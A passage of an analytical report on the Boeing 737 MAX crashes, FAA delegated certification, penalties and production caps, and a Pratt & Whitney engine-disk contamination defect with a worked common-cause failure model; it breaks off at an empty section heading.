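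A MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose. MCAS used only one at a time, switching sides from flight to flight, and did not compare their readings. Such sensors are exposed and easily damaged. By one count, birds and ground equipment had damaged them on American aircraft at least 140 times since the early 1990s. If the sensor in use gave a falsely high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down. When the pilot trimmed it back up, MCAS could push it down again, for as long as the false reading lasted. Investigators using a simulator found that after two uncorrected activations, the control column became too heavy to move.

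Boeing had already built a safer system of the same name for the US Air Force's KC-46 refuelling tanker.

| Feature | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX before the crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors used | At least two | One at a time |
| Movements per activation | One | Repeated |
| Power to push the nose down | Limited | Enough to put the aircraft in an unrecoverable dive |
| How pilots stopped it | Pulled back on the control column | Carried out an emergency procedure to cut power to the stabiliser |

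### What Boeing expected of pilots

Boeing assumed that pilots would treat an MCAS fault as a runaway stabiliser, an emergency in which the motor at the tail starts running by itself. Pilots learn to stop it with two cut-out switches, and the FAA assumes in its guidance that they will react within four seconds. An international panel of regulators later found no studies to support that guidance.

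Boeing's own simulator trials in 2012 also gave reason for doubt. One test pilot recovered in about four seconds, but another took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic", the FAA's term for a failure likely to kill many people and destroy the aircraft. Boeing recorded the slow reaction in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The committee found no evidence that the company told the FAA, airlines or pilots, though no rule required it to.

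Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond to a false MCAS activation within a few seconds helped determine how many sensors the system used. Under FAA guidance, no single failure should be able to cause a catastrophe. If Boeing had given a false activation the most severe hazard rating, one sensor would not have been acceptable. Because Boeing expected pilots to react in time, it chose a lower rating and kept the single sensor.

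The simulator trials were also easier than a real failure, in which a bad sensor sets off several alarms at once. The control column shakes to warn of a stall, and the speed and altitude displays on the two sides of the cockpit show different readings. The NTSB found that Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond to all of these together.

Most pilots did not know that MCAS existed. On 30 March 2016, hours after managers approved the stronger version, the chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the flight manual, saying it operated only far outside normal flying conditions. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the chief technical pilot did.

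Boeing's wish to avoid pilot training was influencing how it described MCAS as early as 2013. That year, staff agreed to present it outside the company as an addition to an existing function, because calling it new might bring "greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA approved the plan.

Boeing responded that its staff had told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about MCAS by name over many years, and had told regulators that it now worked at low speed. Its chief executive said manuals should contain what pilots need to fly the aircraft rather than every detail of its systems. The House committee accepts that Boeing did not completely hide MCAS from the FAA. But these disclosures did little to help the pilots, who had to recognise the fault within seconds.

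Boeing's design also included an alert for when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. The alert might have helped, but a software error disabled it on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing learned of this in August 2017, decided to leave the repair until 2020, and did not tell the FAA or the airlines until after the first crash.

### The engineers' warnings

Several of Boeing's engineers asked about these weaknesses before the aircraft entered service.

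| Date | What an engineer asked | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | Should Boeing rate a false activation as catastrophic, in case some pilots react too slowly? | Boeing kept the lower rating |
| December 2015 | Could the failure of one sensor set off MCAS? | Boeing kept the single sensor |
| June 2016 | What happens if the angle-of-attack reading is wrong? | A colleague replied, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down at once |
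| June 2016 | Is repeated activation a safety problem? | A colleague thought not, though a pilot fighting it could end up badly out of trim |

The 2016 questions followed a test flight on which MCAS repeatedly undid the pilot's trim adjustments. Participants in a review meeting on 22 June decided that other systems would react to a bad sensor, that the effect of MCAS was small in comparison, and that Boeing did not need to redesign MCAS. Boeing later said that its engineers and test pilots had considered repeated activation and judged that crews could handle it with familiar techniques.

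Hindsight makes these messages look more decisive than they were. Boeing listed 201 significant differences between the MAX and its predecessor, and its engineers must have asked thousands of questions about them. After almost any crash, a search of the files would find someone who had worried about the cause. A stronger criticism of Boeing is that it could easily have checked some of the answers. Anyone who knew the software could have seen that MCAS would not shut down when one sensor gave a false reading. Teal, who approved the redesign, told the committee that he had not known that MCAS used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond.

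### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air crew in Indonesia took off with a faulty sensor that a mechanic had just fitted. MCAS pushed the nose down until a third pilot travelling in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser. They landed safely, but the captain did not record how they had solved the problem. The next day a different crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft. MCAS activated more than 20 times before the jet hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

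On 10 March 2019 a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 began giving false readings shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times. The aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll from the two 737 MAX crashes to 346.

One bad sensor could bring down a 737 MAX. Some people blamed the airlines for the crashes, but poor maintenance does not explain that vulnerability. It may explain how a bad sensor got onto the Lion Air jet. Lion Air had a poor safety record, and its mechanic supplied photographs of a different aircraft as evidence of the sensor repair. Ethiopian Airlines had a better reputation, and its aircraft had no known faults before the flight. After the crashes, Boeing changed MCAS to use both sensors and to stop activating repeatedly, and in January 2020 it recommended simulator training for MAX pilots.

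### Did the duopoly cause the crashes?

Morefield thinks the MAX's troubles stem from how Boeing and Airbus depend on each other's moves. In *Duopoly consequences*, an Aviation Week editorial written after the grounding, Karen Walker similarly argued that "duopoly thinking" had made Boeing's executives concentrate on beating their only competitor instead of scrutinising the aircraft's design and training.

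Competition clearly prompted Boeing to launch the MAX. Without the A320neo and the call from American Airlines, Boeing would probably have kept working on a new aircraft. A monopolist could have kept selling the existing 737 for years. It is less clear that having one competitor, rather than several, made the difference.

Rivalry with Airbus plausibly shaped the 737 MAX because a manufacturer with only one major rival has a strong incentive to match that rival's product quickly. If two manufacturers have 100 orders each and one loses 20 to the other, it has 80 orders and its rival has 120. If there were five manufacturers with 100 orders each and the same 20 were split equally among the other four, each rival would have only 105. Aircraft become cheaper to build as a factory makes more of them, and airlines often stay with a supplier for years, so a duopolist that falls behind may face a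 much stronger competitor for a long time.

However, when Boeing loses an order, it loses the same immediate profit whichever competitor wins it. With more manufacturers, a competitor would have been more likely to offer a better aircraft, and Boeing's customers would have had more alternatives. In the duopoly, their only alternative was Airbus, which could not have supplied them all at once, so Boeing could have taken somewhat longer over the design.

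An older case suggests that a less concentrated market can produce the same failure. McDonnell Douglas developed the DC-10 in a close race with Lockheed's TriStar, while Boeing was also selling wide-body jets. The DC-10's cargo door could seem locked when it was not. After one blew open over Ontario in 1972, an engineer at Convair, the fuselage subcontractor, warned in a memo that the fault was likely to destroy an aircraft. In March 1974 a door blew open on a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and 346 people died.

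Airbus sold to the same airlines as Boeing, also faced a single large rival, and also put new engines on an old design, but its A320neo did not suffer crashes like the MAX's. The comparison is imperfect because the A320 is a newer design than the 737 and stands higher off the ground, so larger engines fit under its wings more easily. Airbus had also moved first, which left Boeing to catch up.

Boeing's KC-46 tanker is a better test of the rivalry's effect, because it involves the same company and the same kind of software. Boeing won the tanker contract in 2011 against Airbus's parent company, yet it gave the tanker's MCAS more than one sensor and much less power to push the nose down. Rivalry with Airbus explains Boeing's hurry to launch the MAX and its promise about training, but cannot by itself explain why the MAX's MCAS relied on a single sensor. There is also little evidence that a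 third or fourth manufacturer would have prevented the crashes.

### The merger and the money

Many former employees blame Boeing's merger with McDonnell Douglas in 1997. Harry Stonecipher, who had run McDonnell Douglas, became Boeing's president and said in 2004 that he had meant to change the culture so that Boeing was "run like a business rather than a great engineering firm". Current and former staff told the committee that schedules and costs had gradually displaced engineering judgement.

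There are signs of this in the MAX programme. Managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and Boeing gave Teal shares after the first flight to thank him for keeping to the schedule. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the factory, warned that production pressure was harming quality. He testified that when he said the military would have stopped production, the head of the 737 programme replied that "the military is not a profit-making organization". The factory problems Pierson warned about did not make MCAS dangerous, but faulty factory work did lead to the 2024 accident in which a panel blew out of a MAX.

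It is hard to test whether the merger was responsible for the crashes. The people who contacted the committee did so after both crashes and may not be typical of Boeing's staff, and fourteen years passed between the merger and the decision to build the MAX. If the merger was responsible, then concentration contributed to the crashes, since the merger left the United States with one maker of large airliners. But it would have contributed by changing who ran Boeing, while the duopoly argument is about how Boeing and Airbus compete.

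Boeing could have afforded to develop a new aircraft. The economist William Lazonick and Mustafa Erdem Sakinç calculated that Boeing spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares between 2013 and 2019, and $17.4 billion on dividends. They published these figures in May 2019, so the totals cannot cover all of that year. The buybacks alone would have paid to develop four new aircraft at Aboulafia's estimate, or one at Morefield's.

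Lazonick suggests that this spending may have left too little for testing and safety analysis. This is a doubtful explanation for the earliest decisions, because Boeing chose to re-engine the 737 in 2011 and cut 2,000 hours from the testing of the aircraft's electronics in 2012, both before the period his figures cover. Connecting MCAS to a second sensor, which was already on the aircraft, would also not have cost billions.

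The buybacks are more useful as evidence against a common argument for concentration, that firms with few competitors earn enough to look after safety. Rose found a link between profits and safety, but it seemed to hold mainly for small airlines, which may have been short of cash. Boeing had plenty of money and still cut testing and avoided training.

Avoiding simulator training was a poor risk even in financial terms. By January 2020 Boeing put the cost of the crashes and the grounding at nearly $19 billion. The Southwest discount would have cost at most $391 million at the minimum rate, so avoiding it was worth the risk only if the chance of such a disaster was below about 2%. Other airlines also wanted to avoid simulators, which would raise that threshold. But Boeing's managers probably did not think they were taking this risk, since Teal told the committee that they had believed the aircraft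 was safe.

Investors seem to have been just as confident. Boeing's shares rose from $383 three weeks before the Lion Air crash, which killed 189 people, to $440 nine days before the Ethiopian Airlines crash. That rise gave managers little reason to change their approach after the first crash.

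## Regulating and buying from a manufacturer that cannot be replaced

The FAA and the airlines had more direct ways than investors did to make Boeing change, and federal prosecutors later got involved. But Boeing is the only American maker of large airliners, and Airbus had no spare aircraft to sell, so all three had to discipline a company the country could not do without. The FAA also relied on Boeing's own engineers to check Boeing's work.

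### How Boeing certifies its own aircraft

The FAA certifies a new airliner's design, and then each finished aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate before an airline can fly it. At both stages the manufacturer must show that it has met the rules, and the FAA must confirm this. American law lets the agency assign much of this checking to the manufacturer's employees, an arrangement known as delegated certification.

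The FAA has delegated certification work to manufacturers for more than fifty years, and regulators in other countries delegate too. The FAA does this because its staff is limited, aircraft keep getting more complicated, and the people who understand a new system best usually work for the company that designed it. In principle, it delegates familiar, low-risk work and keeps anything new or critical for itself. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft, according to government figures cited by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

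The FAA used to appoint individual engineers at the manufacturer as designees, each of whom dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which it authorises the company instead. Boeing appoints about 1,500 representatives, who deal with the FAA's specialists through Boeing managers. This spared the FAA many routine questions but made it harder for a worried engineer to reach the regulator. One engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that designees used to expect to lose their livelihoods if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that this check had gone.

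The FAA office that supervised Boeing had about 45 staff. Only 24 were engineers, six of them senior. Each engineer had more than 60 Boeing representatives to oversee. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks on the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016 Boeing had 79 of 91 tasks, including safety documents on MCAS that the FAA had at first kept.

### What the reviews found

After the second crash, the FAA asked specialists from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to join its own in examining how it had approved the MAX. Their report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019), found that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete function in the certification documents (Shepardson and Freed, 2019, *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system*). According to Insurance Journal (2019), the FAA had assigned too few specialists,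 who knew too little about MCAS, and Boeing had put "undue pressures" on some of its employees who acted for the agency.

The reviewers also noticed that the FAA had let Boeing itself accept about 40% of the MAX's certification plans, which did not seem to be common practice elsewhere. This is some of the most direct evidence that a dominant manufacturer got looser supervision than others, although the reviewers had not studied other manufacturers exhaustively and Boeing had long experience with delegation.

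While Boeing was certifying the MAX, its own 2016 survey found that 39% of the representatives who replied perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The House committee documented four cases in which representatives failed to look after the FAA's interests, mostly by not passing on what they knew. Some of these failures broke no rule, because Boeing's representatives did not have to report everything relevant to safety.

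FAA managers overruled the agency's technical experts on the MAX's rudder cables and on lightning protection for the 787. In a 2019–20 survey of the FAA's safety staff, 56% of respondents in the certification branch thought that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the safety staff replied, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to reply.

Congress ordered a further review, by an expert panel, in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The panel reported in February 2024, making 27 findings and 53 recommendations. It described a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of its staff on safety, and found that constantly changing safety procedures confused many employees. Boeing had reorganised its ODA unit to give managers fewer chances to interfere, but the panel thought they could still retaliate against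 representatives, for example through pay.

Delegation would also be hard to supervise with ten manufacturers, and a regulator with the same budget might spread its engineers even more thinly. But having one large domestic manufacturer makes it harder for the FAA to find expertise independent of the industry. The pool of airliner specialists is small, as Ali Bahrami's career illustrates. Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety at the time of the crashes, had been an engineer at McDonnell Douglas, then an FAA manager, then a vice president at a trade association that represents Boeing. He returned to the FAA only after it had certified the MAX, so his career cannot explain that decision.

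### The forecast of 15 more crashes

On 3 December 2018, five weeks after the Lion Air crash, FAA staff estimated that if Boeing never fixed MCAS, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes and 2,900 deaths over its 30-year life. They assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly, now that the agency had sent airlines an emergency directive reminding pilots how to stop a runaway stabiliser.

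The FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019, so the forecast does not mean that it accepted 15 crashes. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years, or 144,000 aircraft-years, is one per 9,600 aircraft-years. With about 350 aircraft in service, seven months of flying comes to roughly 200 aircraft-years, so the forecast implied about a 2% chance of another crash before the fix arrived.

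That figure depended almost entirely on the assumption about pilots, which the FAA already had reason to doubt. One of the two Lion Air crews that had faced a false activation had crashed. If only one crew in 100 failed, the chance of a crash in the first two cases would be about one in fifty. Two cases are too few to establish the true rate, but if half of all crews failed, the same calculation would give about one expected crash before July.

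The FAA let the MAX keep flying. Its analysts presented the forecast to a review board in Seattle on 11 December, but the House committee could not determine which FAA leaders knew about it. Bahrami said he was not familiar with the details. In February 2019 he and his colleagues told the committee's leaders that the Lion Air crash was a "one-off", and a draft review by the FAA's Boeing office found that Boeing had broken no rules in its work on MCAS. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAXs between the two crashes.

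Little evidence suggests that the FAA kept the MAX flying because the country depended on it. American airlines had only 74 of the planes, so a grounding would have disrupted some timetables but not air travel as a whole. The FAA's confidence in pilots better explains its decision. France's nuclear regulator has faced a much harder choice when shutting reactors threatened the country's power supply.

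### Foreign regulators move first

The Ethiopian Airlines jet crashed on a Sunday. By Tuesday, authorities in China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries had grounded the MAX. The FAA told foreign regulators on Monday that it had no data to justify action, and on Tuesday evening it still saw "no basis to order grounding the aircraft".

On Wednesday morning Boeing showed Bahrami the flight paths of the two crashed jets laid over each other. It also told him that a part from the wreckage showed the Ethiopian jet's wing flaps had been retracted, and MCAS works only when the flaps are retracted. Bahrami then told the acting administrator that they needed to ground the fleet. The FAA issued the order at three that afternoon.

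The FAA acted within hours of getting this evidence. But foreign regulators had no better data, and they took the lack of an explanation as a reason to stop flights rather than continue them. They also had less of their own work to defend, because the FAA had led the MAX's certification.

Foreign regulators kept some of this independence when the FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, and the FAA acknowledged that they would have to make their own decisions. Boeing had about 450 finished MAXs waiting for delivery, according to Fortune (2020), which also reported that the European regulator was satisfied with the FAA-led review and was preparing to lift its own ban. But the Europeans had also done their own review and wanted a third source of angle-of-attack data, which Boeing agreed to add later. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023.

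More than one regulator therefore had power over a manufacturer that buyers could not replace. Boeing sells most of its airliners abroad and cannot deliver them where the authorities refuse to let them fly.

### What customers could do

Airlines were in a weaker position. Boeing has a backlog of more than 4,800 MAX orders, according to American Machinist's *FAA Allowing Boeing to Certify 737s, 787s*. At 47 aircraft a month, those would take eight and a half years to build, and Airbus's queue is longer.

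Customers cancelled hundreds of MAX orders in 2020, though the pandemic had also left them with more aircraft than they needed. In January 2024 United Airlines removed the delayed MAX 10 from its plans, and it later arranged to lease 35 Airbus jets instead. But *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Boeing still has 1,555 orders for the MAX 10 from more than 30 customers. Boeing lost market share because of the crashes, which Semafor says helped Airbus pull ahead in deliveries, but it kept its place in the duopoly.

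Investors seem to have expected the duopoly with Airbus to protect Boeing. Boeing's shares fell about 11% in the two trading days after the Ethiopian Airlines crash. At the end of 2019, with its best-selling aircraft still grounded, they were only about a quarter below their peak of that March. DW reported that year that Boeing's troubles were unlikely to disturb the duopoly. But many investors also expected a quick software fix, so the share price is an imperfect measure of how much protection they thought the duopoly gave.

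### The criminal case

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, and Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company kept to a settlement worth more than $2.5 billion, including a $243.6 million fine, $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for the victims' families. Only the former chief technical pilot stood trial, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

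Two days before Boeing's three-year agreement with prosecutors ended, a panel blew out of a MAX in flight. Prosecutors decided in May 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent fraud, and in July the company agreed to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December. He objected to its provisions on choosing an outside monitor, including a reference to diversity, and to the court's limited role.

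In May 2025 the department agreed not to prosecute. Boeing would pay another $243.6 million fine, give the families $444.5 million, and spend $455 million on compliance, safety and quality. It would hire a compliance consultant instead of having an outside monitor. O'Connor thought the agreement did not hold Boeing sufficiently accountable, but he dismissed the case that November because he believed the law gave him no power to keep it open.

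A felony conviction could have endangered Boeing's government contracts, including its military ones, unless officials granted a waiver. That gave prosecutors a reason to avoid a conviction. They instead cited the uncertainty of a trial and the prospect of paying the families sooner, so it is hard to know how much Boeing's importance influenced their decision.

The fines were small compared with what Boeing earns from the MAX. The table uses Moody's estimate of $12–15 million profit on each jet.

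| Penalty | Amount | Number of MAXs that would earn as much |
|---|---|---|
| FAA settlement over earlier violations, 2015 | $12 million | About 1 |
| Criminal fine, 2021 | $243.6 million | 16–20 |
| Second criminal fine, 2025 | $243.6 million | 16–20 |
| FAA fines sought for violations in 2023–24 | $3.1 million | About a quarter of one |

The last figure comes from Fortune (2025). All of these sums are far below the nearly $19 billion that Boeing expected the crashes and the grounding to cost. If money alone could have changed the company's behaviour, that loss should have done so.

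### The door plug

On 5 January 2024 an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 was climbing through about 14,800 feet after leaving Portland, Oregon, when a door-sized panel tore out of its side. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening some airlines use for an extra exit. Eight of the 177 people aboard had minor injuries, and the crew landed safely.

The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) concluded that the four bolts that should have stopped the door plug from sliding upwards were already missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. Workers had opened the plug at the factory so that others could repair rivets beside it. Boeing's procedures required a record of the removal, which would have triggered an inspection after the plug was put back, but nobody made one. Nobody with experience of the job was on duty when the plug was opened or closed,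 and no one said they knew who had opened it. The plug then moved upwards by fractions of an inch over several flights until it came free.

The NTSB blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and supervision. For at least ten years, staff had struggled to follow the company's procedure for removing parts. The FAA had accepted Boeing's corrections, but they had not worked. The NTSB listed the FAA's weak enforcement as a contributing cause.

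The accident is limited evidence of whether the crashes changed Boeing, because MCAS was a design fault and the missing bolts were a factory mistake. A company might improve its design work without improving its manufacturing. But Boeing had also received plenty of warnings about its factories. Under the 2015 settlement with the FAA, it had promised to introduce a safety management system, a formal method of finding hazards before they cause accidents. Boeing was still developing that system when it built the Alaska Airlines jet eight years later, and the NTSB found that the system had not identified the risk.

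The FAA had taken over from Boeing the job of issuing airworthiness certificates and had done so for every new MAX since 2019, but this had not been enough either. Its own inspectors had approved the Alaska Airlines jet. A final inspection is unlikely to find bolts missing behind a cabin wall, so the FAA needed to catch the mistake earlier, on the factory floor.

The regulator responded to the accident much faster than it had in 2019. It grounded 171 similar MAX 9s the next day, without waiting for another country to act.

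### Limiting production

Later that month the FAA told Boeing that it could not build more than 38 MAXs a month until it improved its quality control. The cap was a stronger sanction than a fine. By Moody's estimate, building 38 a month instead of 47 would hold back $108–135 million of profit each month, at least 34 times the $3.1 million in fines that the FAA later sought.

The cap stayed at 38 a month for 21 months, but for much of that time Boeing could not have built more. It delivered only 265 jets of the 737 family in 2024, about 22 a month, because of quality problems and a strike. It reached 38 a month in about May 2025, so the cap directly limited production for roughly five months. Before then, the cap mattered more as a limit on Boeing's plans to expand. Kelly Ortberg, who became chief executive in 2024, told a hearing in April 2025 that Boeing would not speed up until production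 was stable, according to Fortune.

In October 2025 the FAA raised the limit to 42 a month. By August 2026 Boeing was working up to 47 and aiming for 52 in 2027, Quartz (2026) reported.

The long backlog reduced the cap's effect on Boeing. A company with many competitors might lose a sale for every aircraft it failed to build, but most of Boeing's customers had to wait. Much of the profit was therefore delayed rather than lost, while airlines went short of new jets. Even so, a limit on output suits an irreplaceable manufacturer better than a ban or a ruinous fine, because it maintains supply and makes growth depend on better work.

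### Boeing regains its powers

In May 2025, the FAA renewed Boeing's overall authority to do certification work on the agency's behalf for three years. The FAA announced that from 29 September that year it would also let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAXs and 787s, with the company and the agency issuing them in alternate weeks. It had withdrawn that authority for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022.

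Boeing's representatives and government inspectors worked alternate weeks, so their findings could be compared. If Boeing's representatives were more lenient, they should have found fewer faults. The FAA (2026) reported that the two groups had comparable findings over eight months, and it returned full authority over these certificates to Boeing on 20 July 2026. The result is reassuring, but Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the two groups, and similar findings could also mean that both missed the same hidden faults. The agency said its inspectors would spend more time on earlier stages of production, where the door plug error occurred.

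The FAA certified the MAX 7, the smallest version of the aircraft, on 3 August 2026, after almost a decade of review. The FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on the flight controls, safety assessments and pilot alerts, the kinds of work it had delegated too freely on the first MAX. It also required a new engine anti-ice system, because the old one could overheat and weaken the structure around the engine. Boeing had asked for an exemption to deliver the MAX 7 before fixing this, but withdrew the request after the door-plug accident.

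Boeing won an important concession from Congress. The 2020 law had set a deadline of December 2022, after which the FAA could not certify an airliner without a modern system for ranking and displaying cockpit alerts. The 737 lacks one, and Boeing's chief executive warned that the company might cancel the MAX 10 if it had to add one. Congress lifted the deadline in December 2022. A buyer with several suppliers could have let Boeing cancel the aircraft, but airlines had already planned their fleets around it.

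In return, Congress required safety improvements across the MAX fleet, including better protection against false angle-of-attack readings and a way for pilots to silence misleading stall and overspeed warnings. But it tied the deadlines to the MAX 10's certification, which the FAA did not grant until 20 October 2026. Ryan reports that new 737s must have the changes from October 2027 and MAXs already in service must have them by October 2029, eleven years after the Lion Air crash.

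## One defect across a whole fleet: engines and flight-control computers

Every 737 MAX had the same flight-control software, so the fault that brought down two of them was in all the others too. Engineers call this a generic defect, a fault in a design, material or manufacturing process that every unit of the same kind may have. The fewer suppliers an industry has, the more machines one such defect can affect. Airlines have faced two large cases since the MAX. An engine defect that began with ceramic specks in metal powder has grounded hundreds of airliners for years, while a defect in flight-control computers affected about 6,000 airliners but was largely resolved in a weekend.

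### From metal powder to turbine disk

Pratt & Whitney, part of the American aerospace group RTX, makes the geared turbofan, an engine whose gearbox saves fuel by letting the front fan turn more slowly than the turbine driving it. The engine powers nearly half of Airbus's A320neos and every Airbus A220 and Embraer E2.

Hot gas in the engine pushes on turbine blades set around the rim of a heavy disk. The disk spins roughly 20,000 times a minute, so it needs an alloy that stays very strong when hot. If manufacturers cast such an alloy as a large block, the ingredients separate as it cools and leave weak patches. They avoid this by melting the alloy and blasting a stream of it with gas, which breaks it into droplets that freeze into powder before the ingredients can separate. They sieve the powder, seal it in a metal container and press it at high temperature until the grains join. Then they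 forge the solid block into a rough disk and machine it to size.

A ceramic speck small enough to pass through the sieve stays inside the finished disk. It does not bond properly with the metal around it, so stress concentrates there. Each flight loads the disk at take-off and unloads it after landing, so a crack can start at the speck and grow slightly with each flight. The crack starts below the surface, where an inspector cannot see it. Ultrasound can detect it, but mechanics first have to take the engine apart.

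In 2021 Pratt traced the ceramic to tooling that had shed fragments at its powder plant in Clayville, New York. According to The Air Current's *RTX CEO* (2023), powder from that plant goes into the high-pressure turbine disks of all Pratt's modern engines for airliners and business jets.

A burst disk can destroy an aircraft. An engine casing can hold a broken blade, but a casing strong enough to stop a large piece of disk would be too heavy to fly. Manufacturers instead calculate how many flights a disk can safely make and retire it well before they expect it to crack. The ceramic made those calculations wrong. The Sioux City crash of 1989 also began with a flaw in the metal of a disk in the DC-10's tail engine. The disk broke up, and the fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems.

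### How the inspections widened

The first warning was a failure in an older engine, the V2500, which is made by a consortium that Pratt leads. On 18 March 2020, a turbine disk burst through the casing of a V2500 on a Vietnam Airlines A321 as the aircraft accelerated along a runway in Ho Chi Minh City. The crew stopped the aircraft and nobody was hurt.

By 2022 Pratt thought it understood which disks were at risk and when they might crack. On 24 December that year, a compressor rotor broke in a geared turbofan on an A320neo, and the crew abandoned the take-off. The existing orders covered only turbine disks, not this rotor, which sits ahead of the combustion chamber. Pratt reviewed its production records and redid its analysis, which showed that some turbine disks could fail much earlier than it had calculated.

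In July 2023 Pratt recalled 200 engines for inspection by mid-September and another 1,000 within a year. RTX's shares fell by as much as 16% in a day. The company later took a $5.4 billion charge, according to Hartford Business Journal's *Engine issues cost Pratt & Whitney $5.4B in 3Q*. The table, based on the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; International Aero Engines, LLC Engines* (2023) and its successor, FAA (2024), shows how the agency's orders grew.

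| FAA order | Engine | What airlines had to do |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | V2500 | Remove certain first-stage turbine disks |
| September 2021 | Geared turbofan | Remove certain first- and second-stage turbine disks |
| October 2022 | Geared turbofan | Inspect a further group of turbine disks with ultrasound |
| August 2023 | Geared turbofan | Inspect the most urgent turbine disks within 30 days |
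| March 2024 | Geared turbofan | Inspect compressor rotors too, and replace five kinds of part early |

The last of these covers parts made from powder that Pratt produced between November 2015 and September 2021. Airlines could exempt a part if its serial number showed that the powder was made outside those dates, so good records kept the recall from growing further. But the FAA also depended on Pratt to get the deadlines right. It withdrew its first draft in December 2023 after Pratt pointed out an error that would have left some turbine disks in service for much too long.

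The FAA (2024) also proposed inspections for the A220 and E2 engines, and it ordered more for the V2500 in *Airworthiness Directives; International Aero Engines, AG Engines* (2024). Aviation Today (2026) reported that Pratt was widening its inspections again in April 2026 after finding more suspect parts.

### How many aircraft stopped flying

In March 2025, 28% of aircraft with geared turbofans (648 of 2,344) were in long-term storage, according to Emerton's *Single aisle aircraft engines MRO* (2026), a consultancy report that IATA published. Contaminated powder was the main reason, but the count includes aircraft stored for any technical cause. Geared turbofans also had corrosion, oil leaks and worn combustion chambers. Even without the powder inspections, they needed workshop maintenance after 5,000–6,000 flights, compared with 15,000–20,000 for a mature engine.

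Other counts put the peak later. FlightGlobal's *Number of stored jets with Pratt geared turbofans climbed after mid-year* reported that the number rose by nearly 90 between mid-2025 and the end of October, to about a third of the fleet. Ishara's *GTF Storage Crisis Deepens* (2025) gave the totals as 748 and 835. Emerton counted only 560 in July, although both sets of figures come from the aviation data company Cirium. The gap probably reflects how long an aircraft must stand idle before it counts as stored. According to Cirium's *Pratt & Whitney GTF storage policy update*, the company used a special rule for these aircraft until July 2026, when it returned to its normal 60-day threshold.

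Groundings linked to the engine dropped by 25% in the first half of 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Airlines get grounded jets flying again, but engine bills linger* (2026). Derber reported in *MRO Memo* that the leasing company Avolon expected more than 150 aircraft to return to service during the year, but some groundings to last until at least 2028.

Waiting for engines to return from the workshop cost airlines more than the inspection itself. The FAA estimated that inspecting each disk would take 100 hours of labour and cost $8,500, and that a replacement part would cost $171,000. A good workshop should be able to take an engine apart, inspect it and rebuild it in 120 days, but some took 300. At one point, engine problems grounded up to a fifth of Air New Zealand's fleet. Fox (2026) reports in *Solving the supply chain issue* that SWISS dismantled two A220s less than ten years old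 to keep others flying.

Nobody has died in an accident caused by the contaminated powder. The inspections protected passengers by taking aircraft out of service, as a safety system should, but the extent of the problem became clear only after two failures on the runway.

### Why a second engine may not help

Airliners have two engines so that they can fly on if one stops. If each engine fails once in 100,000 flights and the failures are independent, both fail on the same flight once in 10 billion flights (100,000 × 100,000). But if 1% of failures have a cause that stops both engines, both fail about once in 10 million flights, a thousand times as often.

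More generally, if each engine fails with probability *p* and a fraction β of failures are shared, the chance of losing both is

β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)².

Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model. The table uses *p* = 1 in 100,000, IATA's figure of 38.7 million flights a year, and the simplifying assumption that every aircraft has two engines.

| Share of failures that stop both engines | Chance of losing both on a flight | How often worldwide |
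|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10 billion | Once in about 260 years |
| 0.1% | 1 in 99 million | Once in about 2.6 years |
| 1% | 1 in 10 million | About 4 times a year |
| 10% | 1 in 1 million | About 39 times a year |

These rates are illustrative, and modern engines do better. But the formula shows why adding engines does little to protect against a shared fault. A third engine would cut the chance of all the engines failing independently to one in a million billion, but a fault that stops every engine would still occur once in 10 million flights. Making each engine ten times as reliable reduces independent double failures a hundredfold but failures from a shared fault only tenfold.

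Many things other than a defect can make both of an aircraft's engines fail together. In January 2009 an Airbus A320 lost nearly all thrust from both engines after flying into a flock of geese, and the pilots landed it on the Hudson River in New York. A generic defect adds to these causes by giving both engines the same weakness.

### The Trent 1000's second engine

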